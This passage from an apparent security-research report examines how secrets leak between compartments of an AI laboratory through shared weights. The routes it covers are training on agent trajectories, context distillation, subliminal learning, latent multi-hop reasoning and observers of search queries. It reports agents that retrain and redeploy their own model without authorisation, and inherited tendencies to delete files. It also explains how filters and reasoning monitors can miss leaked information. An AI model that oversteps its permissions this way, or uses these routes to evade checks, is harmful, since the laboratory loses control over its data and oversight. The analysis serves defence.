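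An adversary in A who wants to extract B's fragment from the shared weights first needs to know what to ask. *CTIGuardian* (2025), which studies models trained on sensitive security reports, describes an attack for someone who has only a censored copy of the training text. The attacker prompts the model to continue passages that the censor left in, and the continuations may contain the names and details that the censor removed.

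An adversary could also use the approved summaries between compartments to extract memorised text. A summary from B that reads "efficiency on the small test model, by data mixture" reveals few bits about the mixture, but it does reveal B's vocabulary. A prompt that begins in B's own words is more likely to bring out text the model memorised from B than a general question about good data mixtures. If the model learned from many rewordings of that text, the prompt would probably not need to match it as exactly.

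An adversary may also get something useful without recovering any passage. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tested whether a program could identify the subject area of an adapter's training data using only text the adapted model wrote. It was right in 64% of 36 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 50% to 78%. Most of the evidence was in the meaning of the text, not its length or choice of words. An adversary couldn't learn the data mixture this way, but could learn that last night's update included work on data and that the updated model was worth questioning.

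Exact settings are harder to get. Suppose a 20-bit setting, with about a million possible values, has an exposure of 13 bits. The adversary who can rank the candidates then only has to check the top 128 (2 to the power 7). That is easy if a quick calculation can confirm the right value, but if each check takes a training run, 128 runs may cost more than the setting is worth. The weaker adversary has an additional problem, because a model that has only partly retained a fact may output a wrong value with no sign of uncertainty. Asking the same question in many ways would help, since a memorised value should come up more consistently than an invented one.

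Irregular's experiments with agents that retrain their own models produced a similar leak. The same model ran both a coding agent and the application the agent maintained. After the agent retrained it as part of a repair, the model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source. The change affected every service and coding agent that used the model, including those unconnected to the repair.

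Irregular points out that training a model and deploying it may each be legitimate engineering work, but together they can cause lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. An instance in B with permission to do both might use B's notes as training data simply because they were the best examples available. It wouldn't have to send anything to A or write to a shared store, and the laboratory might still believe its shared weights were frozen.

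## Training one agent on another's work records

A laboratory may also deliberately train the shared weights on its agents' trajectories. These are attractive training data because they show how a capable agent solved real problems, including what went wrong along the way. They also contain much more of any secret the agent handled than the notes it chooses to save.

### What a research trajectory contains

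Suppose an instance in B has to find the best share of program code and tries 40 mixtures. Its trajectory might look like this.

| Part of the trajectory | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, and last week's best share (26%) |
| File contents | A configuration file with the share of every kind of text |
| Reasoning | "Loss rises again above 30%, so the minimum is probably a little lower" |
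| Code | A script that sets the share to 0.275 |
| Results | The validation loss for all 40 mixtures |
| Final report | "27.5% program code gave the lowest loss" |

Removing the final report before training would accomplish little. In a 50,000-token trajectory, a 300-token report would be only 0.6% of the text. The configuration file also lists the rest of the data mixture, which isn't in the report.

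Deleting every "27.5%" and "0.275" as well would still leave the results. Suppose the loss was 2.412 at both 20% and 35% code, and 2.403 at both 25% and 30%. A smooth curve through these four points has its minimum at their midpoint, 27.5%. A competitor could also learn from the failed experiments which mixtures aren't worth trying.

### Imitation and context distillation

How much of this ends up in the weights depends partly on what the training rewards. In *imitation*, usually called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the trajectory's tokens one by one. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the usual loss on such text at about one bit per token, which gives an upper limit on the information needed to memorise it. For the 50,000-token trajectory, the limit is about 50,000 bits, or 25 times the size of B's fragment. Most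 of those bits would describe ordinary code and wording, but the method doesn't separate them from the data mixture.

A laboratory can train only on the tokens that the agent wrote. The model would then read the file contents and results only as context, and it might learn to copy numbers from them instead of memorising the numbers, as in OpenAI's experiments with visible codes. It would still be trained to reproduce the agent's own reasoning and code.

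*Context distillation* trains a model to act without its notes as it did with them. Two copies of a model work on the same problem. One, called the teacher, has the notes in its context, and the other, called the student, does not. The software then adjusts the student's weights until its predictions match the teacher's. In the version that Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, developed at Microsoft, the student writes the answer *y* to a problem *x*, and the training minimises the average over all positions *t* of

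KL( student(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where *c* is the notes and KL measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are.

Suppose the next item in a script is the share of program code. Without B's note, the student gives 0.2 a probability of 90% and 0.275 a probability of 10%. The teacher has read the note and gives them 10% and 90%. The difference is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

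and training pushes it towards zero, which it reaches only when the student also prefers 0.275. With imitation, a secret gets into the weights as a side effect, but context distillation is meant to put the notes there.

It could also get past a filter that searches the training text for secret phrases. The student writes its answers without seeing the note, so they may never contain 0.275. The information comes from the teacher's probabilities, which the filter would not check.

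Ye and colleagues tested the method on maths problems and two simple games. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, a model with 4 billion weights solved 9.4% of puzzles unaided and 48.4% with the best available notes in its context. After context distillation, it solved 53.9% without notes. The method also works on standing instructions. A small Llama model answered 59.4% of medical questions correctly without instructions, 66.4% with them, and 76.3% after training moved them into its weights.

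Those results concern strategies and instructions. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to teach facts to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's original training. The researchers also asked the model indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

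| How the model got the facts | Every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 0% | 0% |
| The right article in its context | 91% | 100% |
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Imitating answers to questions about the articles | 80% | 80% |
| Distillation from a copy with extra text in its context | 89% | 98% |

Training on the articles' text taught the model little, which agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that repeating bare statements leaves facts hard to use. Distillation worked almost as well as giving the model the article itself. If the articles contained B's findings, an instance in A could answer questions that depend on the results of B's experiments, even if the questions never mention those experiments.

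The student sometimes began its answers with phrases like "Based on the text…" even though it had no text to refer to. If an instance in A cites notes it doesn't have, the laboratory might take this as a warning that training has moved someone else's notes into the weights. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could suppress these phrases without reducing accuracy by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training. A laboratory that did this to tidy up the model's style would also lose the warning.

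### How much a reward can carry

According to *LoRA Without Regret*, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, teaches a model very little per attempt. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens but ends in a single score. If the score records only success or failure, the attempt supplies at most one bit of information.

Thinking Machines used the argument to explain why even very small adapters work well for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so the scores supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter had 3 million weights, more than enough to store them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes and so received at most about 5.3 million bits.

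The limit would not protect B's fragment even if it applied to secrets. In principle, 2,000 episodes at one bit each could carry the whole fragment, and DeepSeek's training run had more than 2,600 times as many episodes.

The proof also concerns something other than the secret. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update to the weights can be written as

update = g × a

Here *g* is the direction that would make the model more likely to write the same trajectory again, with one number per trained weight. The *advantage*, *a*, is a single number that says how much better than average the attempt scored. Let R be the rule that assigns the scores. The model writes its attempt before it receives a score, so, given everything that happened earlier in training, *g* reveals nothing new about R. Only *a* does, and therefore

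I(update; R | history) ≤ H(a)

where H(a) is the information in the advantage, at most one bit if it has two possible values.

The proof for R does not work for S, B's fragment, if the instance had S in its context when it wrote the trajectory. In that case, *g* depends on every token in the trajectory, and those tokens depend on S. If the instance wrote 0.275 in a script and the script succeeded, the update makes that number more likely in similar circumstances. Apart from the factor *a*, this update is the same as an imitation step. The only general limit left is the amount of information about S in the trajectory, which could contain the entire fragment.

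The one-bit limit does hold if the reward is the model's only source of information about the secret. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes 60 small training runs in which models had to learn a hidden number, and the results agreed with the prediction. The limit is also why reinforcement learning stored none of Tan and colleagues' eight-digit secrets, which the model had to guess. An instance in B can open the file and read the data mixture, so it doesn't have to guess.

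Other features of reinforcement learning reduce the leak. Thinking Machines compared each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If 0.275 appears in every attempt, the successes raise its probability about as much as the failures lower it. But suppose 16 of 32 attempts use 0.275 and 12 of those succeed, while the other 16 use 0.2 and only 4 succeed. The average score is 0.5, so the advantages (score minus average) add up to 12 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 4 for 0.275 and −4 for 0.2. Training would then favour 0.275, which is also the more useful setting to steal because it works better.

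As with imitation, the model might also learn only to copy the number from the file, unless the training software cuts the file out when it shortens the context. None of these studies measured how much of a secret a model retains after reinforcement learning with that secret in its context, so the size of the leak is uncertain.

Related evidence suggests that it isn't zero. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a maths model whose developers published the questions they had used for reinforcement learning. Given only the opening of its usual prompt format, the model sometimes produced one of those questions word for word, followed by a solution. Training had made some questions about a million times more probable, from roughly 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning trains a model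 on its answers and not on the questions, and they could not explain it. In a laboratory, the part of the record that corresponds to the questions would contain B's instructions and perhaps its files.

The attack requires control over the hidden markers that show where a user's message begins. People who download a model have this control, but an adversary in A would have it only if the laboratory's software passed on raw text.

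A model can also improve a lot from few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the bit-counting argument but points out that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten training steps. Its explanation is that most of the bits in imitation are about details irrelevant to the task, while every bit of reward is about success. A model rewarded for good research might learn only a few of B's 100 settings, but they would tend to be the ones that mattered most.

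### Online Experiential Learning

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that combines notes and context distillation to pool what many users' agents have learned. It is designed for a company that can't enter its customers' systems but can collect records of what its model did there.

1. Copies of the model work for users and return their trajectories to the company's server.
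2. The model reads the trajectories one at a time. After each, it adds general lessons to a growing list, which it also reads before writing the next ones.
3. The server repeats this ten times with different random choices, producing ten lists.
4. The server cuts a second set of trajectories off at various points, just before the model's next response.
5. A student writes that response without any list. A frozen copy of the model, with one of the lists in its context, serves as the teacher, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
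6. The company sends the updated model to all users, and the next round begins.

The process needs no human labels or numerical rewards. A round of training took only 20 or 100 steps, with 64 game records per step.

The researchers tested it on Sokoban and Frozen Lake, in which a player crosses a small grid without falling into holes. They removed the rules from the instructions, so the models had to discover them by playing. The table shows the percentage of new games that models won after one round.

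| Game and source of the lessons | No lessons | Lessons in context | After training, with no lessons in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, raw trajectories | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sokoban, extracted lessons | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, lessons from a larger model | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake, the model's own lessons | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Raw trajectories were almost useless for distillation, probably because they contained too much besides the useful information. Extracted lessons worked much better, and the trained models won more games than models that could still read the lessons. Further rounds of training improved the results again. By the third round on Frozen Lake, the model's responses were also about 30% shorter, because it no longer had to work out rules it had already learned. Its ability to follow unrelated instructions hardly changed, so a laboratory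 that checked only for damage to general skills would not detect that the weights had absorbed anything.

These were small models playing toy games, and the "users" were not real customers with secrets. Nobody tested whether an outsider could recover one user's information. But the trained models learned rules that were not in their instructions and that earlier copies had found by experiment. B's data mixture can fairly be described the same way.

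In a laboratory, the three compartments would take the place of the users. Step 4 uses a different set of trajectories from step 2, so a lesson from B could guide the teacher's answer to a problem from A. The student would then learn to solve A's problems as if it had read B's notes. Dong and colleagues also describe a simpler variant that applies each trajectory's lessons only to that trajectory. This would stop B's lessons from shaping the training on A's problems, but all the lessons would still go into one set of weights.

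The extraction step is a poor filter for research secrets. Its prompt specifies lessons that are "concise, high-level, and widely applicable" and useful beyond the current map. A model following it might drop file names and one-off errors, but would have good reason to keep a finding such as the best proportion of program code in training data.

The method also suits compartments that run copies of one model. Lessons from a model's own play helped it more than lessons from a larger model, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too hard for it. Instances in A and B run on the same weights, so B's lessons would come from a model with the same abilities as the learner.

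The method requires only the trajectories, so the training team wouldn't need permission to open B's repository. A laboratory could strictly control access to B's files and still send their contents to the training server every night.

### Traits that survive filtering

A laboratory might respond by filtering the trajectories until nothing in them appears to concern B. But research on *subliminal learning* has found that training data can pass on traits that a reader can't see in it. In a 2025 paper, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love cats and had it write sequences of random-looking numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained another model on the rest. After this training, the second model named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

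The effect appeared mainly when both models had started from the same weights, as instances in a laboratory normally do. *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nature Asia noted as limitations that the mechanism was unclear and that the traits were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. With a medium-sized adapter, "wolf" appeared in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9% before training. The figure fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction that the model had seen during training. The effect was weak or absent with very small and very large adapters, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. If this holds more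 widely, training with adapters would carry a greater risk of subliminal transfer than training all the weights. However, the original experiments also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an agent can pick up unsafe behavior from another agent's work records. They trained a model to delete files and accounts, then had it plan harmless tasks such as recording test results. They discarded every plan that contained a word related to deletion and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the new agent chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

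Part of that increase came from the teacher's very short plans rather than from deletion, because training on short plans makes an agent act sooner. The researchers therefore trained a second teacher on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion, and let the resulting agents investigate before acting. Agents that learned from the deleting teacher still chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of trials, compared with 4.9% for agents that learned from the second teacher. Results varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. All the agents were trained with adapters, which fits Nief and colleagues' account.

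Stronger filtering didn't remove the effect. A language model inspected 1,200 filtered plans and removed only one. The earlier filter may even have conveyed some of the signal. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, depending on the run, so the mix of tasks that remained was evidence of what the teacher tended to do. Similarly, if a laboratory removed all of B's trajectories that mentioned program code, their absence would show what kind of data B had been studying.

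These experiments are about traits, meaning general preferences and habits, and they do not show that a technical recipe can be passed on the same way. Choosing deletion over archiving is a single tendency, which a model can express in thousands of small choices. B's fragment consists of 100 particular settings, which a general tendency can't specify. In one test, Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer deletion only after a certain phrase. Its students did not inherit even this simple condition, though the teacher had learned it less firmly than the plain preference.

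A student can learn some facts that don't appear in its training data if it is trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead of just its text. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained small networks to memorise random labels, which follow no pattern. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the examples and tested them on the others. In one case with three possible labels, students got about 50% of the unseen examples right, compared with about 30% for students trained only on the correct labels. In other cases, students recovered every unseen label because the probabilities contained enough information to reconstruct the whole teacher.

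A language model is much larger than these networks, and reconstructing one would take far more data. But context distillation also trains on the teacher's probabilities. If the laboratory uses a model trained on B's work as a teacher, removing B's facts from the examples may not keep all of them from reaching the student.

### From one release to the next

A laboratory can freeze its deployed models and still let information pass between its compartments when it trains the next version. Suppose it releases version 1 in January and never changes those weights. B discovers its data mixture in March. In September, the laboratory trains version 2 on its agents' best trajectories, and in October it gives version 2 to all three compartments.

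Until October, the shared weights are older than B's secret, so they can't reveal it. Version 2's weights are newer than the secret and were trained partly on B's trajectories. The people in A see no change in the security arrangements, because version 2 is also frozen and an instance in A still starts with an empty context and no shared notes.

The delay has some value. If competitors find the same mixture by August, nothing is lost in October. The delay also gives the laboratory several months to decide which trajectories to use, compared with five hours in Cursor's cycle.

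Public statements don't make clear whether laboratories train on their own research agents' work. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the document that accompanied Anthropic's Claude 4 models lists "data we generated internally at Anthropic" among their training data. That phrase could cover research records or only examples written for training. Anthropic's rules for customers are clearer. Its *Data policies* allow training on consumers' coding sessions if the user leaves a setting on, while Anthropic excludes business customers' sessions unless the customer opts in. Neither rule covers Anthropic's own staff, who by 2026 were delegating a large part of their research to Claude.

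Meta has been more open about learning from internal work. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), citing Reuters, described software that records US employees' clicks and keystrokes in certain work applications and takes occasional screenshots. An internal memo told staff they could improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work". The program records people's computer use, not agents' trajectories, but a screenshot of a configuration file would reveal the same settings.

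Meta has also worried that work records could carry another company's knowledge into its models. Mann reported in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that Meta told teams in an internal document to pause some tasks that used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, because the agents' output might get into Meta's training data. A laboratory that divides its work into compartments faces the same problem when it trains an agent in one compartment on work records from another.

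Once B's knowledge is in version 2, leaving B's trajectories out of version 3's training data may not keep that knowledge out of version 3. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones. Barbero and colleagues argue that this indirectly trains the new model on the older model's data, since models repeat some of what they learned. To test this, they extracted questions from a maths model they had trained with reinforcement learning. A new model trained on 57,000 of these questions performed about as well on four maths tests as the original model.

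Later training can also make memorised information easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) examines three models that had memorised people's email addresses but rarely revealed them. After reinforcement learning on harmless facts that included no personal information, the models revealed more of the addresses. The largest model, with 671 billion weights, leaked the most. Reasoning ability and the rate of refusals stayed about the same. A laboratory that tested version 2 for B's settings and found none would therefore have to repeat the test after every later round of training, even if that training had nothing to do with B.

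## Whether a model can join fragments it learned separately

By the time the laboratory releases version 2, the shared weights may contain something from all three compartments, but an instance in A may still be unable to produce the recipe. The model might *hold* the fragments, meaning that traces of them remain in its weights. It might be able to *recite* each one when asked, or to *join* them, either by using facts from different compartments together or by working out a missing fact from the others. The laboratory divided the work to prevent all three, but the evidence on each is different.

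Suppose B's notes list M7 as the data mixture for a training run called Heron, and C's notes list a 4,000-step warm-up (an opening phase with a low learning rate) as a requirement for M7. C's instances have only the codename for the mixture.

| Outcome | How the laboratory could test for it |
|---|---|
| The model holds both facts | The update raises the probability it gives to "M7" and "4,000" in the original sentences |
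| It can recite them | It can say which mixture Heron uses and, separately, how long a warm-up M7 needs |
| It can join them | It can say how long a warm-up Heron needs, although no document says so |

A model that knows two facts often fails to connect them. Joining therefore needs its own tests, in addition to exposure tests, which measure whether a model holds a fact, and simple questions, which measure whether it can recite one. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes how a model can draw a conclusion without any of the reasoning appearing in its context, either by combining facts it already knows or by inferring a pattern from many separate training examples.

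### Inferring a fact that nobody wrote down

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could use indirect evidence alone to recover a fact removed from its training data. They gave five well-known cities codenames such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between these and other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle, and a few more can narrow it down to a point. Each model trained on about 5,000 examples per hidden city, none of which gave the city's real name.

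The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, with no examples in the context and no written reasoning. Ten models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to tell a typical local food from foods of neighbouring countries, assigning the correct answer a probability of 57%. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when given up to 200 of the examples in context instead, so the models probably worked out the cities during training.

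In another task, each training example showed a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The researchers could identify which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

Models did worse on more complicated problems. After training on the inputs and outputs of hidden functions, they could often write down a simple formula such as x + 14, but they struggled with formulas that combined multiplication and addition. They were also bad at combining the functions they had inferred, even though their training included practice at combining other functions. They beat the baseline by only 6% on questions that required applying one hidden function after another, and by 20% on questions that required adding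 or subtracting functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

B's 40 validation losses resemble the city distances because they still indicate the best share of code after a filter has deleted that figure. But 40 is far fewer than 5,000, and the losses would be scattered through logs and code instead of appearing in a uniform format with the same codename each time. The risk would grow if B ran thousands of similar experiments and the laboratory trained on all of them.

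A later replication suggests that the effect depends heavily on the training method. Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). With adapters on all layers, the model made almost no inferences on either task. An adapter on a single, well-chosen layer worked well for a simple function and to some extent for cities. It worked mostly by pushing the model's internal activity in one fixed direction, which the researchers suggest leads to a concept the model already has, such as Tokyo.

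If they are right, a model could infer that C uses a well-known type of schedule more easily than it could infer one that nobody outside the laboratory has thought of, and only the new schedule is worth protecting. But a secret may not be safe just because it contains an unusual number. Treutlein and colleagues' models also learned functions such as x + 883, which they had probably seen much less often than x + 14.

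The evidence can arrive in different updates. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models used facts from earlier training data to make inferences about later examples of behaviour. But *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with five models that the same tendency to associate concepts produces both correct and false inferences. If Heron had an unusually long warm-up for some other reason, the model might wrongly attribute it to M7. An adversary who asked for a missing setting could therefore get a plausible answer that no compartment had ever found.

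### Using two facts together

The Heron question requires only two links, from Heron to M7 and from M7 to 4,000 steps, rather than inference from thousands of examples. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested this kind of question in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), using facts about invented people. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 such sets, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 sets, the training data also included the question that joins the two facts ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how to answer it. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

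On those 243, the models could recite both facts but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They usually got the answer right when they could write out the intermediate step first.

How well a model joins facts silently also depends on where it learned them. The last row of the table comes from a test of a newer and much larger model in Greenblatt (2026), *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*.

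| Where the two facts came from | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Separate documents in later training | No better than chance |
| The same document in later training | Better than chance |
| The prompt | Better than chance |
| One from later training, one from the model's original training | About 20% correct |
| Both from original training (Gemini 3 Pro) | 60% correct |

The question about the Zorvathine container and liquid nitrogen belongs in the fourth row because only the fact about Zorvathine was invented. O'Neill and colleagues turned off written reasoning in their main tests, so their results confirm that models can combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the steps. But they never asked a model to combine two invented facts, so their tests don't cover the case of B's mixture and C's warm-up, which are both new.

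Balesni and colleagues suspected that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer but not to use it internally to look up something else. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this in a small model trained from scratch on made-up facts. The model could join a new pair of facts if the second had already served as the second step of a joined example, but it failed if it had seen the second fact only on its own. In those cases, its lower layers correctly found the linking item, but its upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output.

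*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from plain-English biographies of 100,000 invented people. Its small models answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but only 1% to 2% of two-step questions about people who had never appeared in a joined context. None of the nine kinds of extra training data tested changed this. For people who had appeared in such contexts during the original training, the best method raised accuracy on new two-step questions to 76%.

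A single wiki page that discusses M7 and its warm-up alongside Heron may therefore help a model join them more than many notes that each mention only one of them. A dreaming process with access to all three compartments would write this kind of page. A laboratory could make silent joining harder by keeping each compartment's material in separate training documents, although the model could still learn to recite every fact.

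This weakness probably won't last. Zhang and colleagues largely removed it in their small model by running the data through the same layers twice, so that the layers that look up the first fact can also look up the second. The largest models have also improved without any such change. Greenblatt's questions combined well-known facts, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Part of the gain came from having the model read the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives it more computation but no information. Without those numbers, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-step questions correctly.

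Greenblatt couldn't turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so he counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes did reasoning that the software didn't return, which would have inflated its scores. Anthropic's Opus 4 reached 31% on two-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro is now about a year old, and current models may well do better.

Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters on prompts of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three each paired two people born in the same year, and the last was the question. The best models answered correctly about half the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and lost most of this advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

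In the running example, whether the model can join B's and C's findings could depend heavily on when it learns them. A nightly update resembles the later training in which Balesni and colleagues' models failed to join facts. But if the laboratory trains version 2 from the beginning with its agents' trajectories in the data, the model learns the findings during its original training, and large models join facts learned that way much more often. A slow release cycle would then delay the leak but make the fragments easier to use together. Nobody has tested this with research records, and results for famous facts might not hold for secrets that appear only a few times in the data.

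### Fragments that arrive by different routes

An instance in A might have A's fragment in its context, B's in an adapter and C's in the model's original weights. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with SHINE, in which a separate network reads a text and generates an adapter from it. They wrote 4,800 questions that took two or three steps to answer, with the facts for those steps spread across the prompt, the adapter and the original weights, and told the model to reply with only the answer. The model could not reliably combine the sources. The main problem was the generated adapter, which interacted badly with both the prompt and the original weights, so ordinary trained adapters might work better.

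Zheng and colleagues also tested what happens when the sources disagree. Over 3,268 questions, the model followed the prompt 57% of the time, the adapter 27% and its original knowledge 9%. An adversary who includes a guess in the question ("Heron uses M5, doesn't it?") may therefore get the guess back even if the weights contain the right answer, so open questions would probably work better.

All this evidence of failure concerns models that have to answer immediately, whereas research agents normally reason in writing first. An instance in A that can recall B's and C's facts could write "Heron uses M7, and M7 needs 4,000 steps" before making a recommendation. The laboratory would then at least have a chance to notice this in the trajectory. If the model joins the facts without writing them down, only the conclusion appears, and a recommended warm-up of 4,000 steps doesn't look like it draws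 on secrets from two other compartments.

### Joining fragments outside the model

An outsider can also join the fragments. Research agents often search the web while they work on private files, and whoever runs the search service can read all their queries. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, measured how much such an observer could learn. They built 1,001 chains of questions from invented internal documents for three companies and a fixed collection of web pages. Each question depends on an earlier answer. In one chain, the agent has to find how much a shop's web traffic grew in 2020, and then the year in which Instagram's share of content equalled that figure. It searches the web for the shop's traffic growth, finds the answer (15%) in a private file, and then searches the web for a 15% share. Neither query alone reveals that the shop's traffic grew by 15%, but someone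 who reads both can guess it.

The observer, another language model, saw only the web queries and their order. It tried to guess what the agent was researching, to answer specific questions about the company's private information, and to state private facts without being given questions. The main leakage rate is the share of tasks in which it got at least one private fact wholly or partly right. The table shows the results for an agent based on Qwen3-4B.

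| Training | Chains with every answer correct | Tasks that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Rewards for doing the task well | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Rewards for the task and penalties for leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Telling the untrained agent not to reveal private information in its searches reduced leakage only to 25.5%, and the reduction came mostly from searching less. Across six models, the instruction's effect ranged from a large reduction to almost none. Training for success alone raised the agent's web queries per chain from 3.8 to 7.4, which gave the observer more queries to analyze. A laboratory that rewards its agents only for good research could unintentionally make them leak more.

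The privacy-aware training uses a small model that estimates the probability P that a list of queries leaks something. It penalises a new batch of queries, *w*, by the larger of

max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

and

max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

where *W* is the new batch together with recent earlier ones. Suppose an agent in B searches for Heron's hardware and then for the effects of 27.5% program code. If the second search alone has a leak probability of 0.3, the first has 0.4 and both together have 0.9, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. The agent is penalised for completing the picture, even though neither search is a problem by itself.

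After this training, the agent still made 5.1 web queries per chain, but the share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%. Removing every name from the queries as well reduced leakage to 1.1% but lowered the share of correct chains to 52.6%.

These rates also depend on how good the observer is. When Gurung and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 100 chains with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, leakage after privacy-aware training was 14.3%, compared with 7.3% for the original observer on the same chains. Opus also found more leaks in the other two versions of the agent, but the three versions ranked in the same order. The test gives the observer every query from one task, separated from everyone else's. A real search provider might see only some of those queries, or see queries from many tasks mixed together, but it could also collect them for months.

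The training method is awkward for a compartmentalised laboratory because training the small model requires a list of the private facts it is supposed to protect. To catch combinations of queries from A, B and C, the list would have to include secrets from all three, and the laboratory would have to keep both the list and the trained model away from every compartment.

The adversary in A can't normally see B's or C's searches, but can combine answers in the same way. If the shared model can recite both fragments, the adversary can ask about Heron's mixture in one session and M7's warm-up in another, then join the answers on paper, which mostly means putting three short texts side by side. This works even if the model couldn't have joined the fragments silently, or would refuse a question about the whole recipe.

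If the fragments refer to each other through codenames, the adversary can paste them into any capable model to join them. Greenblatt put a lookup table for each step in Opus 4.5's context, and the model followed two-step and three-step chains perfectly when the prompt repeated the question and the tables. The adversary could also let the model reason in writing, since nobody would be monitoring it outside the laboratory.

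The recovered fragments don't have to be complete either. Suppose the adversary has all 100 of A's settings and recovers 80 of B's 100 and 80 of C's 100, for a total of 260 out of 300. The missing 40 contain about 800 bits, far too many to guess exactly, but the adversary could start with published values and improve them through experiments. How well this worked would depend on which settings were missing, and the model probably learned the most valuable ones best.

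## Access rules and labels for shared memory

An adversary in compartment A cannot combine notes from B and C if those notes never reach A's instances. A laboratory can try to keep the notes out by telling agents what not to use, filtering search results, or giving each compartment its own store. It can also attach a *label* to each piece of data, listing the compartments that may read it and anything derived from it. These defences all apply to stored text and do not remove what training has already put into the shared weights.

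| Defence | What enforces it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model's own judgement | A forbidden fact that would help with the task |
| Filters on retrieval | The memory software | A way of reading the store that skips the filter, a wrong label or a false identity |
| Separate stores | Separate databases and credentials | Any person, process or tool that carries text between them |
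| Labels on derived data | Software that checks each action before it happens | A wrong label at the source, information in the agent's choices, or a careless release |

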